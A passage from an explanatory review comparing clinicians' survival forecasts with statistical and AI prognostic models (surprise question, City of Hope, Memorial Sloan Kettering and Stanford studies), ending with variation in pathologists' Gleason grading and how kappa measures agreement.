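The clinicians' optimism depended on how they were asked for a forecast. When they chose among three categories of survival time, 503 of their forecasts were too long and 194 were too short. They chose "days", meaning less than two weeks, for only 10% of patients, although 22% died that soon. But when doctors gave percentages, their average estimate of the chance of dying within 15 days was 27%, slightly above the actual 25%.

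These answers contradict each other less than they seem to. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 35% chance of dying within two weeks will choose "weeks" over "days" if she thinks that is more likely. If her percentages are exactly right, about 35 of every 100 such patients will die within two weeks, even though she never chose "days". Some of the optimism in studies that ask for a single answer may therefore come from how the question is asked.

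An average can also look right because errors for different patients cancel out. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the patient survived, 0 if not), so lower is better. For 60-day survival, doctors scored 0.183 and nurses 0.201. Giving every patient the overall survival rate of 43% would have scored 0.245. The clinicians could clearly distinguish patients who were more likely to survive from those who were less likely to, but their scores were far from a perfect 0.

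Forecasts of an exact week were much less useful. Of the 99 patients doctors expected to die in the third week, 11 did, 46 died sooner and 42 died later. Doctors expected 122 patients to die within a week and were right about 94 of them (77%), but 251 patients died within a week, so doctors had identified only 37% of those deaths.

A range can express the uncertainty in a prognosis better than a single date. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), oncologists in Sydney estimated survival for 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, they estimated the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach, as the worst, expected and best cases. The estimates were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of patients died before their worst-case time. Median survival was 12 months. If the risk of death were constant,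 10% of patients would die within two months and another 10% would live for more than 40 months, which a forecast of "about a year" does not convey.

In the review by White and colleagues, no profession was consistently the most accurate. Seven of the 17 studies that compared groups of clinicians found no difference. Some studies suggested that nurses and care assistants were better at recognising that death was very near.

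### The surprise question

Many clinicians avoid dates and percentages by using the surprise question: "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" A "no" flags the patient for a conversation or extra care. The question is meant to counter optimism by having clinicians consider whether death is possible rather than likely.

*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 cohorts with 68,829 patients. Clinicians flagged 69% of the patients who died and left 69% of the survivors unflagged. Of the patients they flagged, 40% died. A doctor may reasonably be unsurprised by a death that had a 20% chance of happening, so the answer isn't wrong just because a flagged patient survives. But the question sets no probability threshold, so each clinician has to choose one. In *Identification of Dutch hospital inpatients with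 possible palliative care needs*, nurses and physicians each flagged about a third of patients but disagreed about 21% of patients.

As with models, the PPV depends on how common death is. An earlier meta-analysis, *The utility of the surprise question*, found a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74.0%. With those figures, the PPV is 12.6% if 5% of patients die and 48% if 25% die. If a family doctor used the question for all older patients, most of those flagged would therefore survive the year.

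Some specialists also flag patients more readily than others. In *The 'Surprise' Question in Haemato-Oncology*, oncologists flagged 31% of their patients, and about 33% died within a year. Blood specialists flagged 6% of theirs, and about 10% died. The oncologists missed 22 of 52 deaths, and the blood specialists missed 41 of 53.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The dispute over whether formulas should replace such judgements is older than any of these studies. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. Someone using the clinical method thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while the statistical or mechanical method applies a fixed rule, such as an equation.

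Meehl found 16 to 20 comparisons of statistical and clinical prediction, depending on what is counted, and the statistical method did about as well or better in all but one. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the statistical method was almost always equal or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated in a 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average.

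Mechanical methods were substantially better than human judgment in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, their advantage was small or absent. The studies covered human behaviour as well as health, so the average is only a rough guide to how doctors compare with formulas at predicting death.

Formulas have several likely advantages over doctors. A formula always gives the same forecast for the same facts, while a doctor may weigh them differently when tired or after an unexpected death. A formula's weights also come from the outcomes of many patients. The Chicago doctors had cared for a median of only five patients with the same diagnosis in the previous year, too few to learn how much a low albumin level should change a forecast. Doctors who refer patients elsewhere may also never find out whether their forecasts were right.

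These are reasons to let a formula combine the facts about a patient, but people still have to collect those facts. Many prognostic scores include a doctor's or nurse's rating of how much the patient can do without help, which no laboratory test measures.

### The broken leg

Meehl also made the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, and then he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the equation, because its developers had too few people with broken legs in their data to give the injury a weight. A medical equivalent might be a patient who has just decided to stop dialysis, if the model was built on patients who continued it.

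The argument is sound for such cases, but it justifies overruling a formula only when the fact is both rare and decisive. Doctors who see exceptions too often will replace good forecasts with worse ones. In practice, the benefit of letting doctors overrule a formula depends on how well they recognise the real exceptions.

*Improving survival prognostication in patients with metastatic cancer through clinical judgment* (Kao, Zucker and colleagues, 2022) offers some indirect evidence. A model called NEAT estimated survival for 73 patients from the number of active tumours, level of functioning, albumin and the site of the original cancer. A physician and a nurse then said whether each patient would live longer or shorter than the estimate. Physicians were right for 60.3% of patients and nurses for 61.6%. With so few patients, the confidence interval for the physicians runs from about 49% to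 72%, so they may have done no better than chance.

The clinicians were right 64.2% of the time when confident and 58.2% when less confident, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap should have been much larger if they had been spotting what Meehl called "broken legs", exceptions that a model misses. But they had to give an answer for every patient, and a group of 73 may contain few or no true exceptions. The study is therefore a better test of everyday adjustments to a model than of Meehl's argument.

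Doctors' forecasts can also improve a model's forecasts when no rare fact, or "broken leg", is involved. They improved a model's forecasts at Memorial Sloan Kettering, but that model did not include cancer stage or how well patients functioned, so the doctors may just have used routine facts that it lacked. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* lists other things that doctors consider, including the tumour's molecular profile, the number of treatments already tried and the response to them. Developers can add such facts to a model, but only a person who notices a truly rare fact can allow for it.

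### Doctors against simple scores

Formulas do not always predict survival better than clinicians. In *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021), none of four established palliative care scores outperformed the PiPS2 clinicians. The clearest comparison was with the Palliative Prognostic Index, which uses five clinical signs to predict whether a patient will survive for less than three weeks, three to six weeks, or longer. The index was right for 54.2% of patients, and the clinicians were right for 62.5%. The two were often wrong about different patients, and the index was right in 245 of the 685 cases that the clinicians got wrong.

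Another of the scores, the Feliu nomogram, was too pessimistic. Its median forecast for the chance of surviving 60 days was 29%, while the clinicians' was 50%, and 47% of patients survived that long. The paper calls the nomogram well calibrated because its calibration slope was close to 1, but the slope can be exactly 1 even when all the forecasts are too low.

The clinicians only matched the Palliative Prognostic score, which sorts patients into three groups by their chance of surviving 30 days. One of the score's six inputs is the clinician's own survival forecast, so the two were not independent. Other researchers have found that the score ranks patients better than doctors do. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which its C-index was 0.64 and the doctors' was 0.56. That study treated the score as a continuous scale, which preserves differences between patients that are lost when they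 are sorted into three groups.

A newer model, PiPS-B, was also about as accurate as the clinicians. It uses blood tests and clinical observations to predict whether a patient will survive for days, weeks or months. In *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, the model was right for 910 of 1,484 patients, and the forecasts that a doctor and a nurse agreed on were right for 914.

Doctors also did respectably in SUPPORT, a large American study in which they estimated seriously ill hospital patients' chances of surviving two and six months. Zhong and Lynn report that the doctors' six-month estimates were not clearly more optimistic or pessimistic than a statistical model's. However, average agreement with a model is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with the patients' actual survival.

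In other settings, a simple score can identify slightly more of the patients who die. *Clinical Frailty Scale, Surprise Question and 1-year Mortality in Older Patients* followed 589 people with advanced kidney disease, 52 of whom died within a year. A frailty scale flagged 125 patients, including 24 of those who died, and the surprise question flagged 112, including 19. Both methods missed more than half the deaths, and the difference of five deaths is too small to show which method is better.

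A recent review, *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, still describes clinicians' forecasts as "often inaccurate and overly optimistic". The PiPS2 results give reason to doubt that this is true of all clinicians, but 86% of the study's doctors were palliative care specialists, and the doctors made just over half of their forecasts on a day when they had assessed the patient. An oncologist who sees a patient every few weeks may do worse. The scores that the PiPS2 doctors matched were also much simpler than a model such as City of Hope's, which uses 493 features.

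## Studies in which doctors and models forecast for the same patients

The doctors in PiPS2 did as well as scores that use a few clinical signs and blood tests. To compare doctors with larger models, researchers collect forecasts from both for the same patients and wait for the outcomes. Using the same patients prevents either from looking better just because it had easier cases. The comparison can still be unfair in other ways, and three large studies of cancer patients show that the result depends heavily on what the researchers asked the doctors.

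### City of Hope: 3,099 pairs of forecasts

In December 2019, City of Hope began requiring its oncologists to answer a surprise question whenever they ordered a new drug regimen for a patient with a metastatic solid tumour. The ordering software asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. By August 2021, 74 oncologists (57 physicians and 17 advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners) had given 3,099 usable answers about 2,041 patients. Zachariah and colleagues paired each answer with the model's closest forecast from the preceding 30 days. The oncologists could not see the model's forecasts, and the model did not use their answers.

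The model gives a score between 0 and 1, so the researchers needed a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. They chose a threshold at which the model correctly predicted the same share of deaths as the oncologists, about 30%, and then compared the false alarms.

| | Oncologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 29.7% | 29.5% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| PPV (95% confidence interval) | 34.8% (30.1% to 39.5%) | 60.0% (53.6% to 66.3%) |
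| AUC | 0.598 | 0.812 |
| Median time from a correct flag to death | 37.5 days | 28.5 days |

By these percentages, the oncologists raised about 400 flags, of which 140 were correct, and the model raised about 220, of which 132 were correct. A hospital that acted on every flag would waste effort on about 260 false flags from the oncologists, compared with about 90 from the model. The oncologists and the model each missed about 70% of the deaths.

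The model's PPV was significantly higher than the oncologists' for breast and gastrointestinal cancers, but not for lung, genitourinary or rare cancers. The smaller groups had too few flags to show whether the PPVs differed. Oncologists flagged very few lung cancer patients, including only 9.6% of those who died. About 14 of their 30 flags were correct (a PPV of 46.7%), compared with about 14 of the model's 22 (63.6%). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points in the oncologists' favour to 43 in the model's.

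The model's advantage came mainly from patients who were very close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues left out forecasts made within 36 days of death, the model's and the doctors' PPVs were comparable. One reason for building the model was to help doctors reconsider treatment, and a flag four weeks before death leaves little time for that, although it leaves time to arrange hospice care. A clinic cannot know in advance which patients will die within 36 days, so a doctor using the model at that threshold would still get the 60% PPV.

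The oncologists also seldom changed their answers. Because treatments changed, they answered more than once for 708 patients, and six times for some. The correct answer changed over time for 155 of these patients, but the oncologists changed theirs for only 31.

The study's design probably made the oncologists look worse at forecasting than they are. They made forecasts only for patients starting a new regimen, and oncologists often stop treatment when they think a patient has only weeks to live. The study therefore left out many of the deaths that oncologists were most likely to foresee. Some of those deaths would have been easy to predict with the model too, but leaving them out probably hurt the oncologists' results more, because the exclusions resulted from the oncologists' own judgement.

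### How a yes-or-no answer lowers the AUC

Most of the gap between the model's AUC of 0.812 and the oncologists' 0.598, which looks barely better than chance, comes from the oncologists having answered yes or no. AUC compares each patient who died with each who survived, and a pair counts as half when both patients got the same answer. The oncologists had a sensitivity of 29.7% and a specificity of 90.0%, so they flagged only the patient who died in 0.297 × 0.900 = 26.7% of pairs and only the survivor in 0.703 × 0.100 = 7.0%. The remaining two-thirds were ties, which add 0.331 to the 0.267 from the pairs they ranked correctly, for an AUC of 0.598.

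The same sum for any yes-or-no forecast simplifies to

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Cutting the model's score at the matched threshold turns it into a yes-or-no forecast like the oncologists', with an AUC of (0.295 + 0.967)/2 = 0.631. The gap between the model and the oncologists is then 0.03 instead of 0.21. The rest of the model's original AUC of 0.812 comes from ranking patients within the flagged and unflagged groups, which the oncologists could not do with yes-or-no answers. Zachariah and colleagues point out that the oncologists' curve has only three points.

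A gap of 0.03 in AUC can matter in practice, since the model raised only a third as many false alarms. The AUC of a yes-or-no forecast is a poor guide to its usefulness. For example, when Zachariah and colleagues counted a patient as flagged only if the oncologist and the model agreed, the PPV rose to 68.6%, the highest in the study, but the AUC fell to 0.557, the lowest.

With an extra assumption, one can estimate what the oncologists would have scored if they had given percentages. Suppose their private sense of risk follows one bell curve among patients who die and another of the same width among survivors. Then

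AUC = Φ((Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(1 − specificity)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the oncologists this is Φ((−0.53 + 1.28)/√2), or about 0.70. For the model it gives 0.82, close to the actual 0.81, so the assumption is at least reasonable for one of the two. A fairer reading of the City of Hope result is therefore something like 0.70 against 0.81.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by not calculating an AUC for the doctors. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians for yes-or-no forecasts of four outcomes in intensive care, including death in hospital. For each outcome, they plotted each clinician's sensitivity and specificity as a point on the same graph as the model's curve. A point below the curve means the model, at some threshold, could have found as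 many events with fewer false alarms. Of the 16 points, nine were below the curve, five were about level with it and two were above.

The method is sound, but the test used only 20 cases. About 15% of the samples in the full dataset came from hospital stays that ended in death, so a random 20 would include about three. Recognising one more of those three would raise a clinician's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Two of the other outcomes, mechanical ventilation and drugs to raise blood pressure, are treatments that doctors choose, so forecasting them partly means guessing what doctors at another hospital decided to do.

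### Percentages at Memorial Sloan Kettering

*Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death* reports a study in which clinicians and a model both estimated the percentage chance that a patient would die within 45 days. Between February and June 2022, researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering emailed the clinicians caring for newly admitted patients with solid tumours, asking for their estimates on the first afternoon after admission. The model, a lasso regression trained on 14,591 admissions from 2017 and 2018, used routine blood tests, age, sex, body size and recent admissions.

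Of the 911 patients in the main analysis, 229 died within 45 days. The clinicians had an AUC of 0.753 and the model 0.834, a difference of 0.081 with a confidence interval of 0.036 to 0.125. The model therefore correctly ordered about eight more of every 100 pairs than the clinicians did. This is better evidence of superior ranking than the City of Hope AUCs, and the model was a fairly simple regression.

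The clinicians' percentages were also badly calibrated. They consistently overestimated the risk of death, while the model's risks closely matched the death rates. Christakis and Lamont had found the opposite error in Chicago, where doctors underestimated the risk of death. At thresholds of 50% and above, acting on the clinicians' forecasts had a negative net benefit, which is worse than taking no action for any patient. At the 50% threshold, this means that fewer than half of the patients whom clinicians gave at least a 50% chance of dying within 45 days died in that time.

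This comparison partly favours the model, because its developers had fitted it to thousands of outcomes at the same hospital, while nobody had corrected the clinicians' percentages. Applying the same recalibration to every clinician's percentages could remove much of the harm, but it could not close the gap in AUC.

Clinicians answered only 31% of the surveys. The researchers see no obvious reason why those who replied would differ from those who did not, and busy wards could plausibly explain the low response rate. But clinicians may have been more likely to answer about patients they knew well, which would make their forecasts look more accurate, or too busy with the sickest patients to answer about them. The data are not enough to determine which effect, if either, was larger.

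The researchers also dropped 69 admissions because the model lacked the data to produce a forecast. The City of Hope study likewise included only answers with a matching model forecast, which excluded most answers from its community clinics. A doctor can give some forecast for any patient, so both studies leave out a practical weakness of the models, which cannot always produce one.

Clinicians who had known the patient for at least a week had an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.728 for those who had known the patient for less time. Outpatient oncologists also had an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.744 for other clinicians. These may be the same finding, because outpatient oncologists tend to have known their patients for longer. Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that knowing a patient worsens a doctor's judgement. A patient's own oncologist can therefore predict better than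 the overall AUC of 0.753 suggests. However, even clinicians who knew their patients overestimated the risk.

The researchers also used the paired forecasts to look for bias. Among patients with similar model forecasts and other characteristics, clinicians put the risk of death 6 points higher for African American patients and 8 points higher for Asian American patients than for white patients. They put it 7 points higher for patients whose main language was not English than for English speakers. The researchers suggest that the model may be less biased than the clinicians. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing both sets of forecasts with the actual death rate in each group, since the clinicians may have known things about these patients that were not in the model's inputs.

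### Survival times at Stanford

An earlier study at Stanford found a smaller gap. In 2015 and 2016, radiation oncologists estimated life expectancy for patients having radiotherapy for metastatic cancer. *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time* (Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared these estimates with the predictions of two models for 879 courses of treatment in 685 patients, whose median survival was 11.7 months. The machine-learning model was trained on the notes, laboratory results and vital signs of 14,600 patients. The traditional model used only performance status, a rating of how well a patient functions day to day. The C-indices below come from *Machine Learning Boosts Cancer Prognosis* (2021), an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

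| | C-index | AUC for one-year survival (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional model | 0.64 | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Radiation oncologists | 0.67 | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.81) |
| Machine-learning model | 0.70 | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81) |

The doctors' AUC fell between those of the two models, which fits the PiPS2 finding that simple scores do not outperform experienced clinicians. But the doctors' interval includes both models' AUCs, so the size of any advantage is very uncertain. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because the forecasts were for the same patients, and a group that is hard to predict lowers all the scores together.

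The Stanford model also read the doctors' own notes, so the study does not cleanly separate machine from human judgement.

### The same information at the same time

In all three cancer studies, the treating clinicians had access to more information than the model used, because they could talk to the patient and ask colleagues. The models did well despite this, which makes their results more impressive as a guide to practice. The difference in information also makes the results harder to explain, because a doctor who forecasts less accurately than the model may have overlooked a blood test or given it the wrong weight.

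In some newer studies, doctors and models have access to the same records. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three intensive care clinicians with an AI agent, Decision2Care, at forecasting deaths among 72 emergency patients from archived records. The agent chooses which records to read, one at a time, and then gives a probability of death. The clinicians had every record available to the agent, a median of 124 per patient, and the agent read about half of them.

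The researchers had deliberately included extra cases that the agent got wrong. After they reweighted the results to represent ordinary patients, the agent had an AUC of 0.90 for death within 30 days, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the three clinicians. For death within 90 days, the agent had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the clinicians. In 20 of the 33 cases where the agent's 90-day forecast was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too, so many of those outcomes were probably hard to predict from the records.

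Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent predicted death as well as the clinicians, but their sample is too small to establish that. An AUC of 0.85 measured on 72 patients, half of whom died, has a confidence interval from about 0.76 to 0.94 by Newcombe's formula. The clinicians had access to the same records as the agent but could not have read them as fully, because they spent a median of 3.4 minutes on each forecast, or less than two seconds per record. They also never met the patients.

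Converting a patient's record into a description that a doctor can read quickly may lose information. In *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison, 35 physicians predicted unplanned hospital admissions from short case descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from the records. The physicians had a pooled AUC of 0.65, while a model that used the original data had 0.79. The best language models reached 0.74 from the same descriptions, so lost information is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

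Sometimes the doctors have more information than the model. *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for 100 patients in Nottingham whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord. The referring oncologists had recorded a life expectancy and probably knew how each patient had responded to treatment. Surgeons and ChatGPT had only a one-slide summary of each case. The surgeons calculated the Tokuhashi score, a standard points score, and ChatGPT made one forecast with that score and another based on the medical literature.

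| Method | Correct overall | Correct if the patient lived under 6 months | Correct if the patient lived over 12 months | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 47% | 30% | 74% | 0.26 |
| Surgeons, Tokuhashi score | 49% | 70% | 19% | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT, Tokuhashi score | 53% | 68% | 32% | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT, literature | 36% | 32% | 48% | 0.10 |

ChatGPT with the Tokuhashi score was right most often, but the overall differences were not significant. Since 56 of the 100 patients died within six months, predicting "under six months" for everyone would have been right more often than any of the four methods. The oncologists had the highest kappa, which allows for chance agreement. They were much better at identifying long survivors, perhaps because they knew which treatments remained, and much worse at identifying patients who would die soon. The test used GPT-4.5 in March 2025, so it is weak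 evidence of what current language models can do.

The timing of forecasts also matters, because a prognosis can change within days. The City of Hope model made its forecasts a median of three days before the oncologists made theirs. The 90-day death rate is 15.2% for the oncologists and 14.4% for the model because some patients died within 90 days of the oncologist's forecast but more than 90 days after the model's. The delay gave the oncologists slightly newer information, so it cannot account for the model's better PPV. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, both forecasts used information from the first 24 hours after admission.

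Doctors can also have different information once they have planned the treatment. ecancer's *Mathematical models out perform doctors in predicting cancer patients outcomes* (2013) describes a lung cancer study in which radiation oncologists made forecasts after first seeing the patient and again after making the treatment plan. A model should be compared with the second set of forecasts if it uses the planned radiation dose, and with the first set if it doesn't.

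### One doctor or several

At Memorial Sloan Kettering, 250 patients had forecasts from two or three clinicians. Only 19% of the pairs of forecasts for the same patient were within 5 percentage points of each other, and 43% were more than 20 points apart. The main analysis used one randomly chosen forecast per patient, so the clinicians' AUC of 0.753 measures the performance of single forecasts from whichever clinicians replied.

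Pooling forecasts from many doctors can also hide how well each doctor ranks patients by risk. Suppose Dr A gives a 30% risk of death to a patient who dies and 10% to one who survives, while Dr B, who is more pessimistic, gives 80% to a patient who dies and 50% to one who survives. Each doctor has ranked her own patients perfectly. In the pooled data, Dr A's patient who died has a lower forecast than Dr B's survivor. One of the four pairings of a patient who died with a survivor is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0.75.

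A model scores every patient on the same scale, which is an advantage when a hospital must choose which patients on a whole ward to see first. This matters less when a single doctor is deciding which of her own patients to talk to. The pooled AUCs from City of Hope, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the study of unplanned admissions combine performance on these two tasks.

Reporting each doctor's results separately shows how much doctors vary and whether the best of them matches the model. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a 2026 study of very small newborns, the clinicians scored between 44 and 60 out of 100 and the model scored 79. At City of Hope, positive predictive value and sensitivity varied widely among oncologists who gave at least 20 answers, while the model's results for the same groups of patients varied less.

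Averaging several doctors' forecasts should improve them, because some of their individual errors cancel out, and the improvement is larger when their errors are less similar. If the clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering follow the bell curves described above, and forecasts from any two of them have a correlation of 0.5 among patients with the same outcome, averaging two clinicians would raise the AUC from 0.753 to about 0.785. Averaging four would raise it to about 0.81, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap with the model. The correlation is a guess, and few hospitals could get four clinicians to assess every new patient. Still, the main analysis at Memorial Sloan Kettering supports only the claim that the model outperformed one doctor, not that it outperformed what the doctors collectively knew.

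### What combining the forecasts adds

When an oncologist and the City of Hope model disagreed, the oncologist was still sometimes right. Readers can estimate the numbers from the published percentages.

| Who flagged the patient | Answers | Deaths within 90 days | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 86 | 59 | 69% |
| Model only | 134 | 73 | 54% |
| Oncologist only | 316 | 81 | 26% |
| Neither | 2,563 | 258 | 10% |

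Patients whom only the oncologist flagged died more than twice as often as those whom neither the oncologist nor the model flagged. This suggests, but does not prove, that oncologists notice something the model does not capture. Many patients in the oncologist-only group may have had model scores just below the threshold, in which case their predicted risk was also higher than average.

A hospital might do better to use the model alone, with a lower threshold, than to act whenever either the doctor or the model raises a flag. Acting on either flag would catch about 45% of the deaths with a PPV of 40%. The bell-curve calculation suggests that the model alone could catch the same share with a PPV of nearly 50%. Treating the two flags as equals gives too much weight to the less accurate one.

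The Memorial Sloan Kettering researchers ran a better test by combining the full percentages from the clinicians and the model. This raised the AUC from 0.834 for the model alone to 0.853, a statistically significant increase. The clinicians' forecasts must therefore contain some information about survival that the model's forecasts lack.

The gain is modest because the doctors' and the model's forecasts contain some of the same information. If the forecasts had been unrelated among patients with the same outcome, combining them would have given an AUC of about 0.88 under the same bell-curve assumption. The doctors may only have supplied routine facts that this model lacked, such as cancer stage, so the gain doesn't show that they have a special intuition. A hospital with this model would forecast better by also asking the doctor, provided that a formula sets the weight given to each forecast.

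Stanford HAI reports on another study in which combining physicians' forecasts with a model's gave the most accurate predictions. In the SUPPORT study of seriously ill hospital patients, researchers reported in 1995 that their statistical model ranked patients by six-month survival about as well as the doctors did. The model's AUC was 0.78, and combining its forecasts with the doctors' raised it to 0.82. Models have changed a great deal since then, but adding doctors' estimates still raises the AUC by a few hundredths.

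*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, a 2026 study, used clinicians' knowledge without asking them for a forecast. It trained a model on the text messages that hospital staff send each other about patients. Nurses often notice that a patient is confused or struggling to speak before any test result changes, and they may message a doctor about it without entering it in a coded field. The model predicted deterioration only modestly well by itself, but combining it with Epic's deterioration index worked better than using either alone.

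In all these studies, a formula combined the doctors' forecasts with the models'. Showing a doctor the model's forecast and letting her decide is different, because she may ignore a correct forecast or defer to a wrong one. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

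## Disagreement among pathologists and other experts

Researchers test a tumour-grading model by comparing its grades with those of pathologists, so the result depends partly on whose grades they treat as correct. They can check a forecast of death more directly. Disagreement over grades also affects prognosis, because many prognostic models, including the breast cancer tool PREDICT, use a pathologist's grade as a predictor.

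### How pathologists grade prostate cancer

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor usually takes ten to twelve thin cores of tissue with a needle. A pathologist then judges how far the cancer has lost the normal structure of the prostate's glands. In Gleason pattern 3, the cancer still forms separate, well-shaped glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed or fused together. In pattern 5, they have mostly given way to cords, nests or single cells. The pathologist adds the number of the most common pattern to that of the second most common, so a tumour that is mainly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4. These scores convert to five Grade Groups:

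| Grade Group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | Any total of 8 |
| 5 | Any total of 9 or 10 |

Whether a prostate cancer is placed in Grade Group 1 or 2 often decides treatment. Doctors consider men in Grade Group 1 for active surveillance, meaning regular checks instead of treatment, while international guidelines favour treating higher grades (Flach, Willemse and colleagues, 2021, *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*).

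That step depends on telling pattern 3 from pattern 4, but tumours change gradually from one to the other. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2019) describes a continuous range of gland shapes that the grading system divides into categories. *Three-dimensional analysis reveals two major architectural subgroups of prostate cancer growth patterns* reports that pattern 3 glands regularly turned into poorly formed pattern 4 glands. A pathologist normally sees only a thin slice of such a gland, and the slice may not show which way the gland develops.

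To tell 3 + 4 from 4 + 3, pathologists must also estimate how much of the tumour is pattern 4. A pathologist who estimates 45% will choose Grade Group 2, while a colleague who estimates 55% will choose Grade Group 3. In *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4*, agreement on this percentage was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for the Grade Group. *Interchangeability of light and virtual microscopy for histopathological evaluation of prostate cancer* likewise reports good reproducibility for Gleason scores but not for the percentage of pattern 4.

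Pathologists have held several international conferences to refine the rules for grading prostate cancer. According to *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, prostate grading is probably better defined than that of many other tumours, but it still relies on subjective interpretation of rules that are often unclear.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two pathologists grade the same way. But two pathologists who both call nearly everything low grade will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the slides. Kappa corrects for this:

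κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pathologists each grade the same 100 biopsies as low or high. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

| | Both say low | Both say high | They differ | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
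|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls 50 low | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Each calls 90 low | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the second row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11. The low value is reasonable because each pathologist found ten high-grade tumours and they agreed on none of them. But kappa stays fairly low for rare findings even when agreement is better. If they had agreed on five of the ten, observed agreement would have been 90% but kappa would have been only 0.44.

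This basic version, Cohen's kappa, treats every disagreement alike, although confusing Grade Group 1 with 5 is much worse than confusing 1 with 2. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa with linear weights penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the number of grades between the two ratings. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so confusing grade 1 with grade 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing grade 1 with grade 2. Fleiss' kappa extends unweighted kappa to more than two raters.

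Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but these labels are conventions. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* describes weighted kappas among specialists as generally "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) or "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80), with general pathologists somewhat lower. On another common scale, a kappa of 0.7 is only "moderate".

### Grading in everyday practice

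In most agreement studies, volunteers grade a set of test slides. Flach and colleagues instead used the reports that Dutch pathologists had written for 35,258 patients between 2017 and 2019. Pathologists assigned Grade Group 1 in 34.1% of reports nationally, but the share ranged from 19.7% to 44.3% across the 40 laboratories. Chance cannot explain this range, because even the smallest laboratory, with 127 reports, would be expected to fall between about 26% and 42% if it graded like the country as a whole.

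Some laboratories may have received more aggressive cancers, so the researchers adjusted about 10,300 reports from 21 laboratories for the patient's age, the year, the level of PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer), the number of cores taken, and the number found to contain cancer. The gap between the highest and lowest laboratory grew slightly, from 17.7 to 20.8 percentage points. The researchers could not adjust for everything, and they mostly did not know whether doctors had aimed the needle at a suspicious area or sampled the prostate systematically, which can change the grade.

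Grading also differed significantly between pathologists within 15 of 21 laboratories. In the laboratory with the most extreme differences, individual pathologists assigned grade 1 to between 21.6% and 67.5% of their cases. Some of that spread may be due to chance, because the analysis included pathologists with as few as 20 cases, and with so few, a share anywhere from about 13% to 55% would not be unusual.

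This design is strong because the pathologists were doing their ordinary work and their grades affected real treatment. But they graded different patients, so nobody can say which grades were wrong or calculate a kappa. The laboratory with the fewest Grade Group 1 cases may have been the most accurate. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* (van Dooijeweert, van Diest and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in Dutch reports on 4,901 patients with an early form of breast cancer.

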